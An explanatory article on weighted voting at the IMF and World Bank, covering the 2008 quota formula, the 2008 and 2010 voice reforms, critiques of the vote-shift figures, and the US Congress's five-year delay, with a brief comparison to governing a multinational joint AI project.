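# IMF and World Bank voice reform, and what it shows about junior membership in a joint AI project

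## How do the IMF and the World Bank divide votes?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank are intergovernmental lenders founded at the end of the Second World War, and nearly every country now belongs. Most international organisations give each member one vote, but in these two a member's votes depend mainly on how much capital it has paid in or promised. The United States therefore has several hundred times as many votes as the smallest members. "Voice reform" is the usual name for attempts to change that distribution, mostly in favour of emerging economies such as China and India.

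The IMF, which has 191 members, lends to countries in financial trouble, typically those that have run short of the foreign currency they need to pay for imports or service debts. To receive the money, a borrower must make policy changes, a requirement called conditionality. The World Bank lends for development. Its voice reforms concern its main arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), which has 189 members and lends to middle-income countries and the more creditworthy poor ones. A second arm gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries.

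### Governors, directors and constituencies

Each institution has two boards. Every member has a seat on the higher one, the Board of Governors, usually filled by its finance minister or central bank head. At the IMF, the governors approve quota increases, admit new members and amend the founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement (IMF, 2024). They normally meet once a year, so they delegate most of their powers to an Executive Board of 25 directors, which discusses each member's economy and approves loans. The Executive Board meets several times a week and usually decides by consensus rather than by formal vote, though any director can work out how a vote would go.

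With 25 seats for 191 members, most countries have to share one. The IMF's *Appendix I. International Reserves* (2025), the opening part of a set of annual report appendices, lists every director and the votes each one casts. As of April 2025, seven countries had a director to themselves: the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia. The other 18 directors each represented a constituency, a group of countries that elects one director, who casts all their votes together. Russia shares its seat only with Syria, while three directors represent 45 African countries and together cast fewer votes than the German director.

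Votes are often divided unevenly within constituencies, too. The Pacific island state of Tuvalu belongs to a group of 15 countries in which South Korea and Australia together hold 81 percent of the votes. India holds 86 percent of the votes in its group with Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Bhutan.

### From quota to votes

The IMF assigns each member a quota, its share of the institution's capital. The quota sets how much the member must pay in, how much it can normally borrow, and what part it receives when the IMF creates new reserve assets. It also sets most of the member's votes. The IMF counts quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own unit of account, worth about $1.36 in April 2025. The rule, as the IMF's *Resources* page gives it, is one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus basic votes, which are the same for every member whatever its size:

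votes = basic votes + (quota in SDRs ÷ 100,000)

The Articles fix members' combined basic votes at 5.502 percent of total votes. These are split equally among the 191 members, so each currently has 1,452.

The United States, the largest member, has a quota of SDR 82,994.2 million, according to the quota table in the January 2026 quarterly accounts of the IMF (2026). That quota carries 829,942 votes, and 1,452 basic votes bring the US total to 831,394. All members together have 5,041,052 votes, so the US voting share (its votes as a percentage of all votes) is 16.49 percent. Its share of quotas is 17.42 percent, so basic votes lower its voting share by a little under one percentage point.

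Tuvalu, the smallest member, has a quota of SDR 2.5 million, which gives it 25 votes. Its 1,452 basic votes bring that to 1,477, or 0.029 percent of all votes. Tuvalu's share is about 56 times what it would be without basic votes, but the United States still has 563 votes for each of Tuvalu's.

Basic votes used to make up a larger share of all IMF votes. *A Challenging Imperative*, a Boston University report on IMF reform (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025), traces that share from 11.3 percent at the founding to a peak of around 16 percent in the late 1950s, when new members were joining without a general rise in quotas. The share then fell to about 2 percent before a 2008 reform raised and fixed it, so that future quota increases cannot shrink it again.

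The IBRD divides votes the same way, using shares instead of quotas. Each share of its capital stock carries one vote, and basic votes make up 5.55 percent of the total, according to the World Bank's *EDS15 IBRD Voting Power* dataset.

### The 2008 formula and the shares members hold

Where does a quota come from in the first place? Since 2008 the IMF has used a formula to calculate what share each member ought to have, and a statement by the IMF (2026) in April 2026 confirmed that this formula was still current:

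calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable enters as the member's share of the world total.

- **GDP** is a three-year average that blends two measures. Output at market exchange rates has a weight of 60 percent, and output at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, has 40 percent. The mix matters a good deal, because the second measure is the larger one for 142 of 190 members.
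- **Openness** adds up a country's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world, averaged over five years.
- **Variability** measures how much its current receipts and net capital flows swing around their trend, as a rough guide to how likely it is to need a loan.
- **Reserves** are its official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets, averaged over twelve months.

The exponent of 0.95, called a "compression factor", helps small members. Raising a share to the power 0.95 multiplies a 20 percent share by about 1.08 and a 0.01 percent share by about 1.58. The IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent, which leaves large members with somewhat smaller shares than before and small members with larger ones.

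The formula guides negotiations but does not settle them. Colodenco and colleagues describe the original 1944 formula as reverse-engineered, with variables and weights chosen to produce shares the major economies had already agreed on. Members also do not apply the results strictly. When they raise quotas, they distribute most of the increase (about 70 percent, on the historical average) in proportion to existing quotas, which preserves the existing distribution. The gap between calculated and actual shares has become very wide for a few countries.

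| Member or group | Quota share by the formula (%) | Actual quota share (%) | IMF voting share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.78 | 17.42 | 16.49 |
| Japan | 4.34 | 6.47 | 6.14 |
| China | 14.61 | 6.40 | 6.08 |
| India | 3.64 | 2.75 | 2.63 |
| The 48 members with the lowest income per person | 2.85 | 3.44 | about 4.6 |

China has well under half the share the formula would give it. The poorest members hold more than their calculated share, and basic votes lift them further, so applying the formula strictly would take votes from them. It would also give Luxembourg a larger gain than Indonesia, which is hard to reconcile with any ordinary idea of economic weight. A likely reason is the formula's openness variable, which favours small financial and trading centres.

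The members with the most votes rank in the same order in the IBRD. The IBRD's *Information Statement* (2025) gives the United States 15.79 percent of the votes, Japan 7.00 percent and China 5.85 percent as of June 2025. Major decisions in both institutions, such as amending the Articles, need 85 percent of the votes, so the United States can block them alone, which makes it the dominant member. A junior member is a full legal member whose votes cannot pass or block such a decision alone. By this definition, even Japan and China are junior members.

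### Why votes follow money, and the case against

The argument for weighting votes is based on the creditors' position. The IMF lends what its members pay in, and in practice it can use only the currencies of members with strong finances. Those members account for about 82 percent of quotas. If each country had one vote, the United States would supply 17 percent of the capital but cast half a percent of the votes, and prospective borrowers could outvote the creditors. Large contributors would be unlikely to pay in on those terms.

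At the World Bank the creditors include private investors. By June 2025 the IBRD had $306.2 billion in outstanding borrowings, while its members had paid in only $22.9 billion of capital. Bond buyers accept this because the members have promised roughly another $304 billion if the bank ever cannot meet its debts. The bank has never had to call on that money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* (2025). A promise from the United States or Japan reassures a bondholder more than one from a country that is itself borrowing from the bank. Borrowers also gain from this backing, since the IBRD's triple-A credit rating lets it raise money cheaply and pass on the savings. On this view, the governments standing behind the debt need enough control to keep the lending sound.

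The main objection is that borrowers have to live with decisions they cannot shape. According to the IMF's own figures, five countries (Argentina, Ukraine, Ecuador, Pakistan and Egypt) owed 80 percent of the credit outstanding from its main lending account at the end of January 2026. Together they have 2.1 percent of the votes. The United States, Japan and Germany, which owed nothing to that account, have 28 percent.

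A country borrowing from the IMF has much more at stake than a bank customer, which seems a reason to give it some real say, if not control. IMF conditions can reach deep into a country's budget and economic policy, and a government in a currency crisis rarely has another lender to turn to. Defenders of the system can fairly reply that no sensible lender lets debtors write the terms of their own loans, but giving borrowers some say need not go that far.

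Other critics accept that votes should follow money and economic weight, but complain that they don't. Colodenco and colleagues calculate that emerging and developing economies produce about 60 percent of world output, measured at purchasing power parity, but hold about 40 percent of IMF votes. Also, of the money members provide, only their quotas count toward votes. Japan has committed SDR 67.0 billion and the United States SDR 56.4 billion to the New Arrangements to Borrow, a standing credit line that backs up the IMF's quotas. These commitments don't add to either member's quota, so they earn no votes on the IMF's boards.

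The IBRD has a similar mismatch. Its retained earnings of $40.4 billion, which came largely from lending and investment, now exceed the capital its members have paid in. The guarantees still matter to bondholders, so the large shareholders contribute more than their cash. This criticism is still awkward for them because critics are holding them to their own principle.

Raising basic votes would divide the junior members. Colodenco and colleagues estimate that doubling basic votes to 11 percent of the total would raise sub-Saharan Africa's share from 4.64 to 5.74 percent and lower China's from 6.08 to 5.75 percent, although China is the member furthest below its calculated share. Tuvalu wants more equality between states while China wants recognition of its size, so a single reform can easily give one of them what it wants at the other's expense.

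Anyone designing a joint AI project, a proposed organisation in which several states together fund and govern the development of the most advanced AI, would face the same choice. A state that brought most of the money, computing power and expertise would be unlikely to accept one vote among many, while the others would hesitate to join a project whose decisions they could not affect. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note written partly with such a project in mind, describes the trade-offs. Unanimity protects small members but makes decisions slow. Majority voting with equal votes is quick, but it is hard to persuade powerful states to accept it. Weighted voting attracts powerful states but exposes everyone else to exploitation. The note tentatively concludes that weighted voting could work among Western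 allies, but cautions that states may tolerate it only in lending institutions, or only where members pay in substantial sums.

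## What did the 2010 reforms change?

The World Bank agreed its main voice reform in April 2010, and the IMF followed in December. Both were working to targets set by the G20, a forum of the largest economies. The financial crisis had forced the IMF to ask for much more money, some of it from China and other large emerging economies, and several contributors wanted votes in return. *Out of the woods* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2014) recounts how G20 leaders responded in September 2009 by promising a realignment, a change in members' relative shares. At least 5 percentage points of IMF quota would go to "dynamic" emerging and developing countries, and at least 3 points of World Bank votes would go to developing and transition (mostly former communist) countries.

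The IMF reported a shift of over 6 percentage points, and the World Bank reported one of 3.13. Under a stricter classification of countries, the shift in votes was about 2.6 points at the IMF and 2.4 at the World Bank.

### The IMF package

The IMF's governors doubled total quotas, from SDR 238.4 billion to SDR 476.8 billion. This was the largest proportional increase in the IMF's history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms*, but much of it was not new money. The United States, for example, would move about $57 billion from the New Arrangements to Borrow into its quota, leaving its total commitment unchanged. The doubling also realigned members' quota shares, because some quotas grew much faster than others.

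The package also amended the Articles so that all directors on the Executive Board are elected. Until then, the five members with the largest quotas had always appointed their directors, while the other members elected theirs. The change made little practical difference to the United States, which has enough votes to elect its own director, but it made it easier for European countries to merge seats later.

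The advanced European members also promised to give up two of their seats. The promise was informal because countries arrange their own constituencies. In September 2012 these members held eight of the 24 seats outright. Belgium and the Netherlands merged their seats that November. Austria took the seat Belgium had left, reportedly planning to rotate it with Turkey, the Czech Republic and Hungary, and Switzerland was to take turns with Poland. Part of the European cut therefore came from richer European countries sharing seats with poorer neighbours, which gave no seats to Asia or Africa.

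The quota and board changes took effect only in early 2016, after a long wait for the US Congress to approve them. They built on an earlier round of reforms, begun in 2006 and agreed in full in 2008, which gave 54 members larger quotas and raised basic votes. The IMF's *Illustration of Proposed Quota and Voting Shares* (2010) lists every member's shares before and after each round. The table below combines some of those figures with the IBRD changes that Vestergaard and Wade list.

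| Member | IMF voting share before 2006 (%) | After the 2008 reform (%) | As agreed in 2010 (%) | Change at the IBRD, 2008 and 2010 reforms together (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.02 | 16.73 | 16.48 | −0.51 |
| China | 2.93 | 3.81 | 6.07 | +1.64 |
| India | 1.92 | 2.34 | 2.63 | +0.13 |
| Brazil | 1.40 | 1.71 | 2.22 | +0.17 |
| Germany | 5.97 | 5.80 | 5.31 | −0.48 |
| Belgium | 2.12 | 1.86 | 1.30 | −0.23 |
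| Saudi Arabia | 3.21 | 2.80 | 2.01 | less than 0.1 either way |
| Ethiopia | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | less than 0.1 either way |

China rose from sixth to third place in the IMF's quota ranking, and India and Brazil replaced Canada and Saudi Arabia in the top ten. These were significant changes for a body whose rankings move slowly, but apart from China, no emerging economy in the table gained more than about half a percentage point from the 2010 agreement.

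### Who gave up the votes?

The United States gave up very little. Its 16.48 percent of the vote at the IMF was still above the 15 percent it needed to keep its veto. At the IBRD, it had 16.38 percent in August 2008, according to *G20 International Financial Institutions Governance* (Guebert 2008), and losing half a point still left it above 15 percent.

The United States produced about 21.6 percent of world output on the IMF's blended measure, so it could have asked for more votes based on economic size alone. The Congressional Research Service notes that the country had instead let its quota share fall over the years, partly to make room for emerging economies, while keeping enough votes for its veto. This was generous in a sense, but going from 16.7 to 16.5 percent of the votes took away little power because the United States could still block major decisions alone. It would have lost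 that ability if its share had fallen below 15 percent.

Saudi Arabia lost the most at the IMF, giving up 0.79 points in the 2010 agreement. Belgium lost 0.56 and Germany 0.50. Venezuela lost 0.32, more than the United States did. Nigeria, South Africa and Argentina also lost votes. The G7, the group of seven major advanced economies, together gave up 1.8 points. In its announcement, the IMF (2010) acknowledged that only half of the shift came from advanced economies, so the other half moved from some emerging and developing countries to others.

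### Testing the IMF's headline figure

The IMF's figure of over 6 points covers only the countries it defined as "dynamic". The definition included every under-represented emerging or developing country, plus any other whose share of world output at purchasing power parity exceeded its quota share, provided it was not over-represented by more than 25 percent. This picks out the countries due to gain and leaves out large losers such as Saudi Arabia and Venezuela, so it is bound to produce a large figure. For all emerging and developing countries together, the IMF's table shows a shift of 2.8 points of quota and 2.6 points of votes.

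China gained 2.27 percentage points of voting share, which left about 0.3 for all other emerging and developing countries. The IMF also counted South Korea and Singapore as part of developing Asia, although it normally classifies both as advanced economies, and together they gained 0.58 points. Excluding these two and China, emerging and developing countries lost about 0.2 points under the 2010 agreement.

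This distinction was easy to miss. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015), a briefing for the legislators who had to approve the package, put the shift to emerging and developing countries at 6 percent of quotas and votes, more than twice what the IMF had calculated for the group.

In the IMF's defence, the G20 had set its target in terms of dynamic economies, and the IMF met that target. A shift between developing countries also has value. India benefits as much from votes that Saudi Arabia gives up as from votes that Belgium gives up, and Saudi Arabia had more than twice the quota share that the formula gave it. The 6-point figure is a fair enough measure of how far the reforms corrected outdated rankings, but a poor guide to how far power moved from rich countries to the rest.

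Starting the count earlier also makes the result look larger. The IMF's *Press Release No. 10/477* (2010) announced that emerging and developing countries would gain over 5 percentage points of voting share, counting the 2008 reforms. The exact figure is 5.3, and the 2008 reforms account for about half of it. They raised the group's quota share by only 1.1 points but its voting share by 2.7, largely because they increased basic votes.

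### The World Bank's two phases

The World Bank also reformed in two steps. In October 2008 its members agreed to double basic votes, to 5.55 percent of the total, and to add a third chair for sub-Saharan Africa. Vestergaard points out in *The World Bank and the Emerging World Order* (2011) that the doubling was the smallest of three options. The largest would have restored basic votes to their 1944 level of 10.78 percent.

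The African chair belongs to the first phase of reform, though accounts of the 2010 reform often include it because it began that November. It was meant to relieve two directors who each represented more than twenty states. Vestergaard and Wade (2025) report in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* that three African countries took the new chair for themselves and the other two directors remained overloaded.

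In the second phase, in April 2010, the bank offered selected members $27.8 billion of new shares, of which they had to pay in only $1.6 billion. The World Bank (2010) announced that this would raise the voting share of developing and transition countries by 3.13 percentage points, to 47.19 percent, bringing the total gain from both phases to 4.59 points.

The directors divided the new shares using a framework that gave 75 percent of the weight to economic size and 20 percent to contributions to the bank's arm for the poorest countries. The other 5 percent went to development contributions, a category that served mainly to protect small, poor members. Vestergaard, who interviewed bank staff and directors, describes several rounds of reverse engineering, in which negotiators adjusted the framework until everyone could accept the result.

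The World Bank reform needed every member's agreement, because each IBRD member has a right to keep its share whenever the bank raises capital. This helps to explain why Saudi Arabia lost so much voting power at the IMF and almost none at the World Bank. The reform framework let large developing countries that were due to lose votes keep them by promising future contributions to the International Development Association, the bank's arm for the poorest countries. According to Vestergaard, the bank included this provision partly to stop such countries from blocking the whole reform.

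China took only about half the increase its economic weight would have justified. Chinese officials reportedly thought that claiming the rest would take too many votes from other developing countries. Some observers suspected that China was wary of the responsibilities of a larger share.

### Vestergaard and Wade's recalculation

The figure of 47.19 percent overstates how close developing countries came to holding half the votes, because the category "developing and transition" included 16 countries that the World Bank itself classified as high-income, among them Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Hungary. *Analysis of World Bank voting reforms* (Bretton Woods Project, 2010) pointed this out within days. *Adjusting to multipolarity in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2011) redid the count using the bank's usual income groups.

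| Group | Before the reforms (%) | After the 2008 phase (%) | After the 2010 phase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing and transition, as the bank counted them | 42.60 | 44.06 | 47.19 |
| Low-income | 3.45 | 3.94 | 3.84 |
| Middle-income | 31.22 | 32.08 | 34.54 |
| High-income | 65.33 | 63.98 | 61.62 |

By this count, low- and middle-income countries gained 3.71 points over the two phases, not 4.59, and high-income countries kept more than 61 percent of the votes. Equal shares for the two groups would have required a shift of 15.33 points, and the reforms achieved about a quarter of that.

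Almost all of the difference between 4.59 and 3.71 comes from South Korea and Singapore, which together gained 0.82 points. Vestergaard calculates that without them, the second phase moved only 2.31 points to developing and transition countries, and the bank would have missed the G20's 3-point target. (Using the income groups gives 2.36.) The bank explained that it had adopted the IMF's 2008 list of countries so that people could compare the two reforms. That is a reasonable motive, though using the list also helped the bank meet the target.

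Vestergaard and Wade go too far when they describe an apparent rise of 12.5 points, from 34.67 to 47.19 percent, as mostly a reclassification effect. The World Bank never claimed such a rise, and it used the same list of countries for both the starting and final figures in its own calculation. Its choice of list made the shift look somewhat larger and the final level look much higher.

Whether the high-income majority counts as a failure depends on what votes are supposed to reflect. If lenders and borrowers ought to have equal power, 61.6 percent for the lenders is far too much. If votes ought to follow economic weight, the case for calling it a failure is weaker. By Vestergaard and Wade's own later estimate, developed countries as a group had a slightly smaller share of votes than of world output in 2009, even before the second phase. The worst mismatches were between individual countries.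 On Vestergaard's figures, Belgium's share of votes after the reform was 2.3 times its share of world output, while China's was only 0.43 times. Matching votes more fairly to economic weight would move them from small European states and some oil exporters mostly to China and other large Asian economies. It would not necessarily do much for borrowers in general.

Agreed shares become votes only when members pay for them. Vestergaard and Wade found in 2014 that several rich countries had since bought more shares than the agreement assumed, while some poorer ones had not taken up all of theirs. By January 2014 developing and transition countries held 44.13 percent of the votes, almost the same as before the 2010 phase, and Vestergaard and Wade concluded that the gains had vanished. That conclusion was somewhat early, at least for individual countries. Japan held 8.28 percent at the end of 2013,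 more than before the reforms, but only 7.00 percent by June 2025.

### Did the reforms protect the poorest?

Both institutions defended their packages as protecting the poorest members. The IMF's figures support this. The low-income group held 4.5 percent of the votes both before and after the 2010 agreement, and 102 emerging and developing countries kept or increased their quota shares. But poor countries outside the protected group could still lose voting share, and Africa's combined voting share fell from 6.2 to 5.6 percent.

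The World Bank's record is more mixed. Low-income countries gained 0.49 points of voting share in the first phase, mainly from the extra basic votes, and lost 0.10 in the second. Vestergaard and Wade treat this loss as a broken assurance, but the G20 had promised to protect only "the smallest poor countries", a narrower group, and low-income countries still gained overall. Although the reform was advertised as giving developing countries more voice, eighteen sub-Saharan countries lost voting share, according to Global Issues' *Africa Has Less Say After Changes in World Bank Voting* (2010), with Nigeria and South Africa each losing about a tenth of theirs.

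The bank also argued that it had been generous. It calculated that raising under-represented members to their economic weight would have moved only 1.3 points in the second phase, less than half of what it delivered. Vestergaard replies that this figure rests on the measure of output least favourable to developing countries. An earlier bank paper had tested eight scenarios, with results from 1.29 to 5.29 points, and the bank quoted a figure from the bottom of that range. It did not release the detailed calculations, so outsiders could not check the figure.

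The other defence was that the 2010 reforms were only a beginning. The IMF's *Fourteenth General Review of Quotas* (2010) had already called the 2008 package a first step, and the IMF now promised to review the quota formula by January 2013. The World Bank committed to reviewing its shareholding every five years and to "equitable voting power" over time. The Express Tribune's *WB elevates China voting power* (2010) reported that China's finance minister, Xie Xuren, welcomed the bank's reform and called it "only part of the ongoing process".

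Small shifts were easier to accept if more were to follow, but the World Bank's members had agreed on very little about what should come next. Developing countries generally took "equitable" to mean that they should hold half the votes, while many developed countries rejected that goal. The compromise also ruled out using the 2010 framework as the basis for the next review in 2015, so negotiators would have to start again on a question that had taken them years to settle.

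## Why did the IMF reform wait five years for the US Congress?

The IMF's governors adopted the reform on 15 December 2010. The US government had helped to shape it, and it left the US veto intact. But the reform could not take effect without the approval of Congress, which came only in December 2015. It took effect on 26 January 2016.

The United States needed Congress's approval to consent to the reform because of a law that dates from 1945, when Congress authorised the country to take part in the IMF. A section of that law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, bars the president and anyone else acting for the country from consenting to a change in the US quota or accepting an amendment to the IMF's Articles unless Congress passes a law allowing it. The 2010 package called for both a quota change and an amendment.

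### How one missing approval stopped everything

The governors set the terms in a resolution, the IMF's *Fourteenth General Review of Quotas and Reform of the Executive Board* (2010). No member's quota could rise until three things had happened:

1. Members holding at least 70 percent of quotas had consented to their own increases.
2. The amendment creating an all-elected Executive Board, usually called the Board Reform Amendment, had entered into force.
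3. An earlier amendment, part of the 2008 reform, had entered into force. This happened in March 2011.

The Board Reform Amendment had a higher threshold. Three fifths of the members (113 of the 188 at the time), holding 85 percent of the votes, had to accept it. The United States held about 16.7 percent, so the other 187 members could reach 83.3 percent at most.

Congress could block the quota increase only because the resolution tied it to the amendment. The United States could not have stopped it just by withholding consent to its own increase. The quota increase required consent from members with 70 percent of quotas, and by March 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service, 163 members with 80 percent had consented.

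The US demanded that link. *Impasse at the IMF* (2015), a Bretton Woods Project briefing by Robert Wade and Jakob Vestergaard based on interviews with IMF staff and directors, gives two reasons. The first was to protect the US veto. If every other member had paid for its quota increase while Congress was still deliberating, the US quota would have stayed at SDR 42.1 billion out of a total of about SDR 436 billion, which is less than 10 percent and far below the share the veto requires.

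The second reason was to keep pressure on the Europeans, who had promised to give up two board seats. If they stalled, the United States could hold back the quota increase. In practice the link also helped the Europeans, because their deadline was the first regular board election after all three conditions had been met. Each year that Congress delayed gave them another year to give up the seats.

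### The failed attempts of 2012 to 2014

Members had promised their "best efforts" to finish by the IMF's Annual Meetings in October 2012. The IMF published running counts of how many members had accepted the Board Reform Amendment.

| Date | Members that had accepted | Their share of votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 80 | 55.1 |
| Mid-January 2014 | 141 | 76.1 |
| Mid-January 2015 | 146 | 77.1 |
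| *Every member except the United States* | *187* | *about 83.3* |
| *Required* | *113* | *85* |

At first, Congress was only part of the problem. By June 2012, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Canada and Switzerland had not accepted the amendment either (IMF, 2012). Adding the US votes would have brought the total to only about 72 percent of the voting power, so the reform would probably have missed its first deadline anyway.

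The Obama administration was also slow to ask Congress for approval. Stuenkel, in *How long can the United States hold back IMF reform?*, writes that it waited until after the 2012 presidential election to avoid a controversy. It had some reason to expect one, because members of Congress who disliked the use of the United States' 2009 IMF pledge in the eurozone debt crisis had already introduced bills to take the money back. The administration first included the reform in a formal budget request for the 2014 fiscal year, more than two years after the governors' vote.

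Congress left the reform out of the spending legislation it passed in January 2014. By then, 141 members had accepted the amendment, 28 more than the rules required, but they held only 76.1 percent of the voting power (IMF, 2014). The amendment could not take effect without the United States, whose acceptance alone would have raised the total to nearly 93 percent.

Two months later, during the crisis over Russia's annexation of Crimea, President Obama asked Senate Democrats to attach the IMF reform to an aid package for Ukraine. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee meeting on 12 March, a Republican supporter called Ukraine "a poster child" for the IMF's work but conceded that the quota reforms would be "a little bit more difficult on our side of the aisle" (*Business Meeting*, 2014). The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3, and on 24 March the full Senate voted 78 to 17 to take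 it up.

A day later Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, removed the IMF provision. He thought a majority of senators wanted it, but said it was "headed to nowhere in the House," according to The Hill's *Reid drops Ukraine demands*. A spokesman for John Boehner, the Republican speaker of the House, had said the same. A Democratic aide said the provision would have fallen short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, but the Republican senator John McCain was "supremely confident" that it had more. Roll Call's *Reid Dropping IMF Provision From Ukraine Bill* (2014) reported that Bob Corker, the senior Republican on the committee, also supported the reform, while Ted Cruz led the campaign against it.

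In 2014, the firmest opposition in Congress came from the majority party in the House of Representatives. That was enough to hold up an agreement among 188 countries, because a bill must pass both chambers to become law.

*Developing countries seek new path for fund governance reform* (Bretton Woods Project, 2014) noted that the IMF agreed a $17 billion loan to Ukraine at the end of April without the reform. This weakened the argument that Ukraine urgently needed the reform. In December Congress passed another annual spending law with no IMF provision. Edwin Truman, a former senior US Treasury official, counted four failed attempts by the administration to get the reform through Congress. His *What Next for the IMF?* (2015) urged other countries to prepare to reform the IMF without US participation.

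### What opponents in Congress objected to

The simplest objection was cost. House Republicans opposed doubling the US quota, an increase of SDR 40.9 billion, or about $63 billion at early 2014 exchange rates (about $57 billion by late 2015, because the dollar had risen). The administration replied that the total US commitment would not grow, since the money would come from the US credit line in the New Arrangements to Borrow. Truman made the same case in *The Congress Should Support IMF Governance Reform*, writing that the legislation would not need "one additional dime of the taxpayers' money."

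This was right about the size of the commitment, but moving the money could still have a budget cost. When Congress approved about $108 billion in new IMF commitments in 2009, it had to set aside $5 billion against possible losses. The cost of the 2010 reform depended on whether budget officials judged quota money riskier than the credit line. The United States had never lost money on its quota, so the risk was probably small.

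Critics had a better point about control. The IMF can draw on the New Arrangements to Borrow only after participants with 85 percent of the commitments agree to activate it, and the United States can block activation. Each activation lasts up to six months. Quota money is available for any loan that a simple majority of the Executive Board approves. By moving $57 billion from the New Arrangements to its quota, the United States would therefore give up a veto over how the money was used, even though its total commitment stayed the same. The Congressional Research Service accepted that this could mean "some loss of U.S. control," and the administration's reply about the size of the commitment did not address it.

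Opponents also disliked the IMF's very large loans to European countries. The IMF normally limited a country's total borrowing to 600 percent of its quota, and could exceed that limit only if the country's debt was likely to be sustainable. In 2010 it created a "systemic exemption" that let it exceed the limit even when the debt looked doubtful, if a crisis could spread to other countries. Greece's 2012 loan was 2,159 percent of its quota. The Congressional Research Service judged that the IMF probably could not have justified its loans to Greece, Portugal and Ireland without the exemption.

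Many emerging and developing countries also complained about the European loans, according to Bretton Woods Project. They thought Europe was using its excess votes and board seats to lend to itself on a scale no other region had enjoyed. House Republicans and governments in Asia and Latin America shared this grievance, but only the Republicans could hold up the reform over it.

Some opponents also doubted that emerging economies supported the IMF's existing norms, and feared that giving them more votes would produce policies less favorable to the United States. During the Ukraine debate, the objection focused on Russia, whose quota share would rise from 2.5 to 2.7 percent. Inter Press Service reported that Senator Marco Rubio objected to "giving Putin's Russia something it wants." Supporters answered that the United States would keep its veto, and that it was better to have countries such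 as China and Brazil committed to the IMF than building alternatives to it.

Wade and Vestergaard attribute much of the delay to ordinary politics rather than to these arguments. Many Republicans were reluctant to approve anything Obama wanted, and since hardly any voters cared about the IMF, legislators could demand major concessions for their support at little risk.

In December 2011, with the House already under Republican control, Congress authorised the United States to accept the World Bank's increase in basic votes and to buy its part of the new shares agreed in 2010 (U.S. Code, *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*). That law and another in 2013 authorised about $865 million in cash for World Bank shares, while the IMF reform did not increase the US commitment. Giving developing countries more votes was therefore probably not the main obstacle. More likely explanations are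 the IMF's European loans, the much larger sums involved, and the administration's delay in asking Congress.

### What Congress obtained in 2015

Congress finally approved the reform in the annual spending law of 18 December 2015. It authorised the United States to accept the Board Reform Amendment and to take up its quota increase. It also attached conditions, which the Congressional Research Service summarised as the bill went through:

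- **Exceptional lending.** The Treasury could not move the money until it certified that it had taken "all necessary steps" to seek an end to the systemic exemption.
- **Consultation.** The US director has to consult Congress before approving very large loans, and the Treasury has to send Congress a justification and an analysis of the borrower's debt.
- **The credit line.** The US commitment to the New Arrangements to Borrow fell from $95.9 billion to $39.1 billion, and was to expire in December 2022 unless Congress renewed it.
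- **Reports.** The Treasury has to report every year on changes in IMF policy. Congress also asked for studies of how to improve US participation in the IMF and how to account for its cost.

The Executive Board repealed the systemic exemption in January 2016 "with active U.S. support," according to the U.S. Treasury's *Annual Report on Lending, Surveillance, and Technical Assistance Policies* (2016). The exemption had nothing to do with voting shares, and the other members had already agreed to the reform without requiring its repeal. Congress had in effect used a five-year-old agreement to obtain a change in the IMF's lending rules.

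It was a fairly minor concession for the others, though. IMF staff already wanted to drop the exemption, and the Center for Global Development's *For the IMF Package in the Omnibus Budget, a Sigh of Relief* (2015) noted that this seemed to have wide support among members. Most of the other conditions applied to the US Treasury. The expiry date was potentially more serious, because the IMF would have to depend on Congress again within seven years to keep part of its backup funding.

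With the US votes in place, the amendment entered into force 39 days after the law was enacted. The quota increases followed in February 2016, as members paid for them.

### What the other members tried

For most of the five years, the other members set deadlines and expressed regret, but none of their statements carried a penalty for the United States. In January 2014 the Executive Board said that it "deeply regrets" the delay. In April, The Washington Times (2014) reported, ministers announced that the IMF would develop "options for next steps" if the United States had not ratified by the end of the year. The year ended without ratification. According to the IMF (2015), the board then proposed agreeing on interim steps by 30 June 2015, while stressing that these would be no substitute for the 2010 reform. That date passed too, and in September the G20 called the reform its "highest priority."

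Members had some more forceful options. The boldest that Truman considered was to move the IMF's reform and financing into a new structure that might not include the United States. The discussions in 2015 were mostly about two milder options.

**Decoupling** meant cutting the link between the quota increase and the Board Reform Amendment, so that quotas could rise without approval from Congress. Paulo Batista, then Brazil's director at the IMF, argued for this in April 2015. But cutting the link would have required 85 percent of the votes, and therefore US agreement. The United States would also have lost its veto until Congress approved the US quota increase.

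The other members could have promised not to bring any decision requiring an 85 percent majority to a vote in the meantime. Directors and staff told Wade and Vestergaard that the United States would never rely on such a gentlemen's agreement, especially as the BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) together held almost 15 percent of quotas and were close to having a veto of their own. An IMF paper on the options was so sensitive that only a few numbered copies existed.

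**Ad hoc increases**, a more promising option, would have raised quotas only for the most under-represented members, such as China and India. US law requires Congress to approve a change in the US quota, but not a US vote to raise another member's quota, so the administration could have supported the increases on its own. The increases could also have left the US veto intact. Total quotas would have had to grow by only about 2.6 percent to give China the full share it was promised in 2010, and the United States would still have had over 16 percent of the votes.

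The Indian and Brazilian directors both said in September 2015 that they expected an interim solution of this kind, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Developing countries seek to bypass stalled IMF and World Bank reform*. But the board had not yet discussed it, well after the June deadline. Carmichael (2015), in *It's Not Over until It's Over*, had found no consensus in May on what an interim solution should involve. The administration was avoiding any public position on decoupling that might upset its negotiations with Congress. Congress passed the law in December, before members had agreed on an interim solution.

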